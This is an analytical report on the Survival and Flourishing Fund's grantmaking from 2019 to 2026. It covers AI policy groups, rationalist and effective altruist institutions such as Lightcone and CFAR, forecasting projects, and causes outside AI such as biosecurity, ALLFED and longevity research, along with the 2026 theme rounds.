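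MIRI belongs to this group despite its history in mathematics. In January 2024 it announced that it no longer expected AI alignment research to succeed in time and would put policy and communication first. SFF's Recommenders gave it thirty times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Main track Recommenders in 2025, but the Main track supplied just $46,000 of MIRI's money. The rest came from the Freedom Recommenders (Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous person). Recommenders from different tracks could talk to each other, so the separation wasn't complete. But there is no sign that Bourgon and Soares directed much money to their own employer, and their presence may have reduced MIRI's support from the Main track if they had to leave MIRI out of their rankings.

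MIRI has no grant of its own in 2026. After Moskovitz's $10 million gift that year, it may not have needed one.

### Priorities, laws or Recommenders

Tallinn's priorities favour regulation, but SFF doesn't attribute the growth in policy grants to them. According to its FAQ, SFF doesn't target a type of organisation, and the outcome of any round "varies based on who reviews it".

The growth also coincided with the first serious attempts to regulate advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In California, the Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder transparency law sponsored by Encode and the Secure AI Project.

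These laws may have attracted some of the grants, but the evidence doesn't prove it. SB 1047 overlapped with Tallinn's priorities, which include off-switches. The Action Fund had $1.12 million of its $1.62 million in Speculation Grants before the 2024 round ended, so some of that money may well have arrived while the bill was still under consideration. AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards of the kind the European law depends on, received $184,000 in 2024 and $328,000 in 2025, together with Holtman Systems Research. Several of the groups were also trying to get the laws passed, so influence could have run in both directions.

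Tallinn gave $6 million less to policy in 2026 than the year before, although he still wanted regulation and legislators were still interested in AI. This counts against either factor as a complete explanation for the earlier rise. Changes in who judged the applications and who applied fit both the rise and the fall better.

SFF doesn't try to assess whether the lobbying worked. It says in its FAQ that it generally doesn't track what recipients do after a grant.

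### Fairness and the universities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created the Fairness and Freedom tracks in 2024 partly because of American party politics. SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) argues that some values have champions mainly on the left or mainly on the right, so a panel looking for bipartisan agreement can neglect them even if everyone would benefit. SFF therefore gave fairness and freedom separate reviewers. It says that neither track exists to support a political side.

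The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) lists four aims for the Fairness track. They are to empower the "global majority", resist monopolies in advanced AI, prevent conflict and abuse arising from discrimination, and bring a wider range of people into AI governance. In practice, the track's Recommenders put about half of their money into universities in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025. These are the main university grants, in thousands of dollars:

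| Recipient | Year | Grant | From the Fairness track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Pierson, Berkeley | 2024 | 365 | 365 |
| AI Governance Lab, Brown | 2024 | 326 | 326 |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility, Cambridge | 2024 | 280 | 233 |
| Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab, Rhode Island | 2024 | 163 | 163 |
| Vanderbilt University | 2024 | 38 | 38 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2025 | 311 | 154 |
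| Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | 2025 | 170 | 170 |
| Collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley | 2025 | 141 | 141 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 results show that only the Fairness track funded these eight recipients, except at Cambridge and Oxford, where other tracks also contributed. Only two of the eight are on the 2026 list, the Berkeley cybersecurity collaboration with $57,000 and Vanderbilt with $5,000. The collaboration had received $522,000 in early 2023, when SFF had no Fairness track, so having special reviewers didn't help it much.

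Outside the universities, the track gave $258,000 to JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, in 2024 and $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation in 2025.

### Beyond the United States and Britain

SFF can recommend grants to charities in most countries, except those the United States treats as foreign adversaries. Even so, most of the policy money has gone to American and British groups.

The ILINA Program in Kenya, which trains African researchers in AI governance and safety, is the main exception in Africa. It received $369,000 in 2025 and $580,000 in 2026, although nearly four-fifths of the 2026 amount is a matching pledge. In 2025 the Main track gave ILINA more than twice as much as the Fairness track did, even though empowering the global majority is an aim of the Fairness track.

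In Australia, Good Ancestors Policy received $171,000 in 2024 and $532,000 in 2026. Moskovitz gave nearly all of the second grant. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which this report classifies as technical, was also the payee for $667,000 granted to Neo Research in 2026.

Policy groups in continental Europe received about $0.9 million in 2024, $1.1 million in 2025 and $2.9 million in 2026. PauseAI Global, whose payee is a Dutch foundation, received half of the 2026 total. The Simon Institute in Geneva, which works with the United Nations, has the longest funding record, with four grants since 2022. Other recipients include SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety in France, Langsikt in Norway and Pour Demain in Switzerland. Most are small groups that received grants of $50,000 to $400,000. Funding such a group is a fairly cheap way to get a specialist into a country's AI debate, if the group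 can also find other donors.

### The smaller share in 2026

Policy groups received slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, but their share of the round fell because technical funding grew much faster. The recipients also changed a great deal.

Groups that received 44% of the policy money in 2025 ($7.8 million) are not listed in 2026. They include all four American lobbying groups: the AI Policy Institute, the Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Their absence is consistent with Habryka's account of the halted Speculation Grants, but PauseAI Global's $1.5 million shows that SFF was still willing to fund some campaigning.

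The combined total for the 19 policy groups that received grants in both years rose from $9.6 million to $13.4 million. Grants to the Effective Institutions Project rose by $1.8 million, and those to the Oxford China Policy Lab and Legal Advocates rose by almost $0.9 million each. Most of the increase for these three groups came from Moskovitz. Groups with no 2025 grant received about $5 million, including $646,000 for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and $523,000 for Technology Strategy Roleplay, which runs simulations of how an AI crisis might unfold.

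## Grants for rationalist and effective altruist institutions

In 2019 SFF listed $840,000 for three community institutions, 47% of the year's total. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, received $320,000. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, received $260,000 each. By 2025 funding for community institutions had more than tripled, to $2.7 million, but their share of the total had fallen to 8%.

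The share fell mainly because the total on SFF's list grew 19-fold between those years. Community institutions would have needed $16 million in 2025 to keep their share, and they probably couldn't have spent that much. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, used only about $3.1 million in donations that year. Recommenders also had many more organisations to choose from, since METR, FAR AI and Palisade Research didn't exist in 2019. The 2019 share may also have been lower than 47%, because SFF's list omits the $1.09 million Tallinn gave late that year. If none of that went to these three organisations, their share was 29%.

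The narrower totals below, in thousands of dollars, cover only the two main rationalist organisations, Lightcone and CFAR. They are sums of the entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page, including matching pledges in full but excluding the hardware round and the Initiative Committee.

| Year | Lightcone | CFAR | Share of the two | Share of all community institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
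| 2019 | 260 | 260 | 29% | 47% |
| 2020 | 430 | 254 | 13% | 23% |
| 2021 | 1,935 | 1,207 | 16% | 33% |
| 2022 | 1,000 | 450 | 8% | 17% |
| 2023 | 2,143 | – | 7% | 16% |
| 2024 | 514 | – | 3% | 10% |
| 2025 | 1,311 | – | 4% | 8% |
| 2026 | 3,682 | 5 | 6% | 9% |

The 2024 share rises to about 6% if the Initiative Committee's grants and the hardware round are included. The recovery in 2026 came from Moskovitz's money, as only 2% of Tallinn's money in that round went to the two organisations.

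### LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure

SFF's donors have given or promised Lightcone $13.2 million since 2019, the most of any recipient. That total includes $1.92 million from the Initiative Committee. The Alignment Research Center and METR, which began as a team there, come next with $8.6 million combined, followed by the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm with $8.0 million.

The first grants to the LessWrong team funded its website. The team renamed itself Lightcone in 2021 as it expanded into other projects. It ran shared offices in 2022 and early 2023, then turned a former hotel in Berkeley into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and residential programmes. It also wrote the software for the S-process and, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, ran Lightspeed with about five evaluators.

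SFF's list doesn't show how much each project received, but Habryka's figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate. Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million in rent from groups that used it. Donations covered the $0.4 million gap, plus another $1 million in interest that Lightcone had deferred from 2024. LessWrong and everything else used about $1.7 million, so nearly half of the donated money went to Lighthaven.

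Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, in which Scott Alexander promoted Lightcone's fundraiser, mentions some of Lightcone's other work, including the websites for *AI 2027*, for MIRI's book and for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Lightcone also receives grants on behalf of smaller projects. In 2025 it was the payee for $1.2 million meant for John Wentworth, David Lorell, AI Lab Watch and Missing Measures. It charges them nothing, whereas fiscal sponsors usually keep 6% to 12%.

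Lightcone's listed grants don't quite match what it was paid. Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp put up $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and treated most of this as an advance on later grants. The list leaves out the advance and overstates some later payments, because Tallinn expects to pay only half of what a round recommends for Lightcone until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million. Under the 2025 pledge, Lightcone was to receive 25 cents for each outside dollar, up to $650,000, but this arrangement reduced the new cash to 12.5 cents per dollar, up to $325,000.

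According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightcone received $1.311 million in 2025, including $1.245 million from the Main track and $26,000 from the Freedom track. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Recommenders, publicly calls Lightcone his first choice among charities. But he sits on the board of CFAR, once Lightcone's parent organisation, and SFF is strict about such ties. Habryka estimates that SFF has usually barred about half of its Recommenders from recommending Lightcone. Barring them guards against favouritism, but it probably reduces Lightcone's funding and leaves the decision to people who know it less well.

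Open Philanthropy used to be another large institutional donor to Lightcone. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other projects. Good Ventures then stopped funding this kind of work, and Habryka suspects that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, keeps a blacklist that includes Lightcone.

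Before 2026 he warned that Lightcone would probably close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million, and that it would need $2 million to carry on as before. Moskovitz's $3.01 million in the 2026 round would cover about a year and a half at the $2 million rate. Open Philanthropy gave almost exactly the same amount in 2023, mostly with Moskovitz's money.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

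CFAR received the largest grant of the first half of 2021, $1.21 million, just ahead of LessWrong's $1.06 million. The timing is odd because CFAR (2025) gives 2012 to 2020 as its active years and says it then went quiet until mid-2025. The grant was for general support, and SFF's list doesn't include the Recommenders' reasons for giving so much at that point.

SFF granted CFAR another $450,000 in late 2022. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) describes that month's workshop as CFAR's first mainline workshop since 2022, so the gap in its SFF grants from 2023 to 2025 roughly matches the gap in its mainline workshops.

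CFAR was also the receiving charity for $7.7 million of Lightcone's money, more than three times the $2.2 million it received for itself.

The $5,000 listed for 2026 probably understates SFF's support for CFAR. CFAR told donors that it had received $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025, but neither the home page nor the 2025 results include the payment. It was most likely a Speculation Grant that SFF later counted against the 2026 round. If so, CFAR accounts for $145,000 of the $505,000 gap between that round's announced total and its lower listed total.

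Even with that money, CFAR is much smaller than it was. It fell short of its latest fundraising goal, and its instructors now work part-time. Anna Salamon, its co-founder and director, says most of its donations before 2021 came from people worried about AI, who gave because the workshops recruited researchers for MIRI or seemed to help in some other way.

CFAR has since stopped asking for money on the grounds that its workshops will reduce AI risk, and Salamon regrets having judged guests too much by how useful they might be to that cause. If donors don't respond to the new approach, she would rather close CFAR than go back to the old one. The change makes CFAR a harder choice for a Recommender whose main aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe.

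### Effective altruist bodies

80,000 Hours received the largest grant of SFF's first round, $280,000. It received another $40,000 later in 2019 and $180,000 in 2020, but since then only $12,000 from a grant round and $200,000 from the Initiative Committee. According to Habryka's figures, its annual budget has reached about $15 million, so a grant the size of its early ones would now make little difference.

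The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the movement's main online forum, has received $534,000. Most of this came in late 2023, when its events, online and community health teams each received a grant. It received $117,000 in 2025, all from the Main track, and $12,000 in 2026 for its AI events team.

In 2021 the Centre received no grant of its own, but it was the payee for $5.3 million in grants to other organisations and funds, 27% of all the money SFF listed that year.

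By contrast, funding for the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR) rose in 2026. Formerly called the EA Hotel, it houses people in Blackpool, England, while they study or work on effective altruist projects. It received $82,000 in 2021, $224,000 in 2022 and nothing for the next three years. In 2026 Tallinn gave it $646,000 outright and a matching pledge of $239,000, more than he gave Lightcone in that round. The Recommenders he trusted had evidently not turned against community institutions in general.

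### Funds that pass money on

Regranting funds received $2.8 million in 2021, 44% of that year's community money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers and small projects, received $675,000 in the first half of the year and $1.42 million in the second. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist groups and services, received $699,000.

Later grants were smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund received $692,000 in 2023. In 2024 the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, founded by some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, received $530,000. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, received $150,000 in 2022 and $522,000 in 2024, plus $700,000 from the Initiative Committee. Manifund received $90,000.

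None of these has an entry for 2025 or 2026. SFF may have needed them less once it had Speculators to make quick grants to small groups.

SFF's list shows grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, but not who eventually received the money or what they did with it. This can greatly change the division by cause. If the fund had spent all of its 2021 money from SFF on technical AI safety, that category would have received 39% of the year's total instead of 28%, and community institutions 22% instead of 33%. The fund also supports other work, so the true figures lie in between.

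Money can also come back to an organisation that SFF already funds, as when the EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025. Habryka helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund became a Lightcone programme in 2025. Finding out how much of Tallinn's money ends up with rationalist organisations would require tracing every grant these funds have made.

### Forecasting projects

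Forecasting projects have received about $3.7 million from SFF's rounds, mostly in a few large grants. Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events, received $343,000 in 2022 and $1.24 million in early 2023. Metaculus, which collects and scores forecasts, received $750,000 in 2025, nearly nine-tenths of it from the Main track. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, received $200,000 in 2020, $461,000 in 2022 and $62,000 in 2024.

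None of the three has a grant for 2026. Sage Future, which builds forecasting tools, is the only forecasting group with a sizeable grant that year. It received $298,000, almost all from Moskovitz, after receiving $170,000 from Tallinn in 2025.

### Whether community institutions reduce AI risk

The main argument for these grants is that they bring capable people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* gives a similar reason for a two-year grant of $1.035 million, which is that CFAR's workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it.

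In 2020 Open Philanthropy tried to measure such effects. It surveyed about 200 people whose work on catastrophic risks it valued, and asked what had helped them get into that work. It weighted the answers by how important it thought each person's work was, then compared each organisation's score with its cost. One unit of influence cost $46 at LessWrong, $88 at 80,000 Hours, $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum, and $273 at CFAR.

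These figures are decent evidence that LessWrong mattered, but they probably overstate the benefits of everyone on the list. The survey went only to people who had ended up doing work Open Philanthropy liked, so it would have missed anyone who read LessWrong and then did something useless or harmful. The grantmaker who had worked on Lightcone's funding doubted the method captured negative effects well. He also guessed that extra money buys less at LessWrong than at most grantees, because its users write most of the content. He still thought donors who shared Lightcone's aims could reasonably rank it among their best options.

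Habryka puts more weight on influence, saying that ideas from LessWrong have clearly shaped the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. That may well be true, but it's an awkward boast for an organisation that calls its stance towards those companies fairly adversarial. If LessWrong helped to inspire the race to build advanced AI, its influence could have done more harm than good. One of its supporters worries instead that politicians might have taken the danger more seriously if they had first heard about it from eminent professors.

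Some critics object to Lightcone in particular. A former donor regrets his gift partly because Lighthaven hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Habryka told the donor he would also rent the campus to AI companies for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. Donors who gave to keep Lighthaven open as a place to work on preventing disaster have some reason to feel misled, although the rent reduces how much Lightcone needs from donations.

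The same critic thinks a website shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Lightcone says that new submissions have more than tripled, that many are AI-written text moderators have to sift through, and that its staff earn roughly 70% of what they could in industry. Habryka estimates that advertising would bring in only about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million. LessWrong needs donors to cover that gap, but the gap doesn't explain the size of its budget.

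Personal ties are another reason for caution. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biography of Andrew Critch, he co-founded CFAR before he established SFF, and SFF's largest recipient wrote the software that divides SFF's money. Habryka acknowledges the danger of building a system that funds his own organisation, and says he never felt comfortable applying to Lightspeed for Lightcone for this reason. CFAR's grants dwindled even though Critch still advises SFF, which also counts against simple favouritism.

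One donor accepts that Lightcone helps nearly everyone in AI safety but still prefers to give elsewhere. In his hypothetical example, there are ten kinds of safety work, each worth one unit, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, so a donation to Lightcone is worth two units. If he can find policy work worth five units, he should fund that directly. LessWrong is therefore a better choice for donors who can't tell which work is best than for donors who can. SFF uses a panel of Recommenders to judge which work is best, so they might favour specialised groups even if they thought LessWrong was as useful as ever.

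## Grants for causes other than AI

In 2019 SFF listed five grants for causes other than AI, totalling a fifth of that year's money. The Longevity Research Institute, which tested possible anti-ageing drugs, received $160,000, and a meditation project called OAK received $100,000. The Charter Cities Institute, the Earth Law Center and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) shared the remaining $100,000.

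The share has since varied between 4% and a quarter, and was 12% in the 2026 Main Round. The category has received about $25 million since 2019. In 2022, about two dozen recipients shared the money, and none got more than $500,000. In later years, the total depended on a few large grants. In 2025, for example, two biosecurity groups received 63% of the category's money. Without those grants, the category's share of the round would have been 4% instead of 10%.

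These are the main recipients, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The amounts are sums of the entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page and include matching pledges in full.

| Recipient | 2019–20 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLFED | 10 | 1,154 | 427 | 1,159 | 113 | 30 | 673 | 3,566 |
| SecureDNA | – | – | – | 835 | 128 | 1,500 | 692 | 3,155 |
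| SecureBio | – | – | – | 548 | 254 | 754 | 927 | 2,483 |
| Foresight Institute | – | – | 80 | – | 51 | 175 | 1,113 | 1,419 |
| Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1,358 | 1,358 |
| Less Death | – | – | – | – | – | 220 | 753 | 973 |
| Charter Cities Institute | 118 | 137 | 261 | 315 | 119 | – | – | 950 |
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | – | – | – | 700 | – | – | – | 700 |
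| New Science | – | 698 | – | – | – | – | – | 698 |
| Ovelle Bio | – | – | – | – | – | 667 | – | 667 |
| Center for Election Science | 44 | – | 437 | 96 | – | – | – | 577 |
| The Unjournal | – | – | – | 565 | – | – | – | 565 |
| 1Day Sooner | – | – | 500 | – | – | – | – | 500 |
| Pronatalist.org | – | – | 482 | – | – | – | – | 482 |

### Biosecurity

SecureDNA and SecureBio have together received $5.6 million since 2023. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from manufacturers, and a malicious customer could order the parts of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA provides free software that compares each order with a list of hazardous sequences and flags any match, so that the manufacturer can find out who the customer is before making the DNA. SecureDNA encrypts the orders because manufacturers don't want to reveal what their customers are researching.

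SecureBio has a wider range of projects, including searching wastewater for new viruses. It also tests whether AI models could help somebody make a biological weapon, so some of its money could reasonably count as AI safety spending.

SFF lists no grants to specialised biosecurity groups in 2020 or 2021, the worst years of the Covid pandemic. The first came in early 2022, when 1Day Sooner, which represents people willing to be deliberately infected in vaccine trials, received $500,000. RADVAC, which designs simple vaccines that volunteers can make themselves, received $13,000 in the same round. In late 2023, Fønix, a Swedish project to design shelters against biological weapons, received $378,000.

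Three smaller grants, to Technologies for Pandemic Defense, Blueprint Biosecurity and Panoplia Laboratories, bring the biosecurity total to about $6.8 million. More than four-fifths of that went to SecureDNA and SecureBio.

### Food after a catastrophe

ALLFED studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocks sunlight, or if electricity fails across a continent. Ordinary farming would then produce far too little food, so ALLFED looks at substitutes such as seaweed and protein grown from natural gas.

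ALLFED has received the most of any recipient outside AI, with grants in eight of SFF's fourteen rounds, but the amounts have varied widely. Almost two-thirds of the total came in 2021 and 2023. ALLFED received $1.16 million in the first half of 2023, nothing in the second half, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. The 2025 recommendation was smaller than the $40,000 ALLFED had already received as a Speculation Grant.

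Moskovitz provided $562,000 of the $673,000 for 2026, so the apparent full recovery depended on his money. Tallinn, who had paid for nearly all of the earlier grants, gave $19,000 outright and a matching pledge of $92,000.

ALLFED's grants fell 97% in two years and then rose twentyfold, and it's hard to see how its work could have changed enough to justify this. The Recommenders and the options available to them both changed between those rounds. An organisation that has to employ researchers can't easily plan around such grants, even if the seven-year total is generous.

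### Longevity and reproduction

SFF lists about $2.6 million in grants for longevity, more than 80% of it from 2026. The LEV Foundation, led by the biologist Aubrey de Grey, tests combinations of anti-ageing treatments on mice. Most of its $1.36 million in grants came from Moskovitz.

Less Death received $753,000 in 2026. In 2025 it was the payee for the Vitalism Charity Project, part of a movement that wants society to make defeating death a priority. The European Biostasis Foundation, a cryonics group, received $103,000 in 2021. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

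Another $1.8 million went to three projects related to having children. Pronatalist.org, run by the American couple Malcolm and Simone Collins, campaigns for higher birth rates. It received $482,000 in late 2022, slightly more than the Center for Applied Rationality got in the same round.

The other two are scientific. The Church Lab Meiosis Team, in the geneticist George Church's laboratory at Harvard, received $700,000 in early 2023. It was trying to reproduce meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, outside the body. Ovelle Bio, a company that wants to make human eggs from stem cells, received $667,000 in 2025 and seems to be continuing the same line of work commercially. If the technique succeeds, it could help infertile women. It could also let parents choose among far more embryos than they can now, which many people find troubling.

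### Science and government

Several recipients have tried to improve how scientists work. New Science, which wanted to give young biologists an alternative to the usual university career, received $698,000 in 2021, including $51,000 from Jed McCaleb. The Unjournal pays experts to review economics and social science papers in public, so that good research doesn't have to wait for a journal. It received $565,000 in early 2023. Neither has received another grant. In 2026 the Center for Open Science, which encourages researchers to register their plans before starting a study and to share their data, received $408,000.

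Convergent Research, later the payee for Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, received $389,000 for its own work in 2022.

Grants for government reform have mostly stopped. The Center for Election Science promotes approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. It received $437,000 in late 2022 and a final $96,000 a year later.

The Charter Cities Institute supports new cities with their own business laws and regulations, mainly in poor countries. It received grants in six rounds between 2019 and 2024 but none since. The next grant for this idea came in 2026, when Pronomos Capital Management received $250,000 for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions.

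Better science and better government might help with almost any future danger, including AI, which is presumably why Recommenders who care about existential risk chose them. But the benefit is spread so widely that nobody can tell how much a grant has contributed to it.

The Foresight Institute is the hardest of the large recipients to classify. It runs programmes on nanotechnology, longevity, neurotechnology and AI safety. Its $1.1 million for 2026, nearly all from Tallinn, was for general support. Counting all of it as AI money would lower the share for other causes in 2026 from 12% to 10%.

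### The smallest grants

Four entries from the first half of 2022 have no obvious connection with existential risk:

- $30,000 for AddisCoder, which teaches programming to secondary-school students in Ethiopia
- $30,000 for the foundation of the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, a state boarding school
- $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society
- $10,000 for the MISE Foundation, an education charity in Ghana

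The Recommenders probably had little to do with these four grants. The Cave Exploration Society's $20,000 was a Speculation Grant that exceeded the panel's recommendation, and the other three amounts are also multiples of $10,000, as Speculation Grants usually are. A single Speculator who favoured the charity could have put each grant on the list.

Aaronson may plausibly have recommended the grants to the two American-style gifted programmes, AddisCoder and the Maine school. While he was advising SFF, he asked his blog's readers to suggest charities, and the first example he gave of what interested him was advanced maths and science teaching for children, which both programmes provide.

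### How a grant for another cause gets through

Recommenders don't have to follow Tallinn's priorities, and the 2025 results show how few of them it can take to fund another cause. These are the amounts each group of Recommenders gave to seven recipients outside AI that year, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Synthetic Mean Recommender | Recommended | Speculation Grants |
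|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 1,500 | 80 |
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 754 | 20 |
| Ovelle Bio | 559 | 0 | 108 | 667 | 305 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | 7 | 213 | 0 | 220 | 340 |
| Foresight Institute | 33 | 142 | 0 | 175 | 30 |
| Panoplia Laboratories | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| ALLFED | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The Fairness track funded none of them. SecureDNA's $1.5 million was the fourth-largest grant of the round, and 95% of it came from the Main track. The SecureDNA and SecureBio grants together used about 15% of the money that the Main track's six Recommenders directed. One or two of those Recommenders must have rated biosecurity very highly.

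By the time the software allocated the money in the Synthetic Mean column, SecureDNA may already have had as much as the average Recommender thought it could use well. The zeros in that column therefore don't show that the average Recommender disliked biosecurity.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) marks Ovelle's grant with two asterisks in its results, which means that at least two Recommenders objected to it. The only other recommendation with an asterisk, out of almost ninety, was $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, which had one. SFF doesn't give the objectors' reasons. They may have had ethical doubts about laboratory-made eggs, or thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

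Although the grant was divisive, $108,000 of Ovelle's money came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. A few very enthusiastic Recommenders can make an average high. If one Recommender gives a project a score of 10 and five others give it 0, it has the same average as a project that gets about 1.7 from all six.

The Speculators had also favored Ovelle and the Vitalism Charity Project, which had two of the five largest totals of Speculation Grants in the round. Vitalism kept $120,000 more than the Recommenders thought it should have. Tallinn, who made the final decision, let the Ovelle grant stand.

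The Charter Cities Institute's last grant, in 2024, came about in a similar way. All $119,000 came from the Freedom track's three Recommenders, and at least two people on the panel objected.

This makes funding for other causes unpredictable, because the next panel may have nobody who ranks groups in fields such as biosecurity above the AI organisations competing for the same money.

### The 2026 theme rounds

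SFF's three theme rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each have their own Recommenders, who see only the applications for that theme. An animal charity therefore competes with other animal charities, not with AI organizations such as METR.

The climate round covers clean energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystem restoration and campaigns for new policies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers AI's present effect on the environment tiny on a global scale, but it thinks much larger effects, good or bad, are plausible in the coming decades. It focuses on carbon emissions because they are fairly easy to measure and already matter worldwide.

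SFF bases its animal welfare round on its mission, which refers to sentient life and not just to people, and it is highly confident that animals are sentient. It also argues that how people treat animals now could influence the values developers build into AI systems, and so how those systems later treat all sentient beings. The round is open to projects on farm-animal laws, alternative proteins and communication with other species, whether or not they involve AI.

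The third round is closest to SFF's usual concerns. If AI outperforms people at everything, it might replace them, and SFF sees improving human bodies and minds, especially intelligence, as a way for people to keep up. It wants both technical research and philosophical work on how to use the results. It sought Recommenders who knew about stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, and preserving and scanning brains. Ovelle or the LEV Foundation would have fitted easily into this round.

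Climate and animals are much newer areas for SFF. The clearest earlier grants include $154,000 over three rounds to the Earth Law Center, which argues for giving nature legal rights, and $50,000 in 2022 to the Sentience Institute. In the 2026 Main Round, the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication, received $111,000. SFF estimated a minimum of $2 million for each theme round, which would be many times what these groups received.

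Applications closed on 10 June for climate, 24 June for animal welfare and 8 July for self-enhancement. SFF had not named the recipients or the Recommenders by 21 November.

If the three theme rounds stay within their estimates, they will raise the 2026 total for other causes from $7.4 million to between $13.4 million and $19.4 million. The upper figure is more than SFF listed for these causes from 2019 to 2025 combined. The rounds would need to add a little over $11 million for the category to match its record share, set in 2022.

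Some of the new grants will probably involve AI, because SFF says it is particularly interested in projects that combine AI with climate work or animal welfare. If a third of the theme money went to projects that belong in the AI categories, the share for other causes would be 16% to 20% instead of 19% to 26%.

Biosecurity, food security and election reform have no theme round, so SecureDNA and ALLFED will still have to compete with AI organisations in the Main Round.
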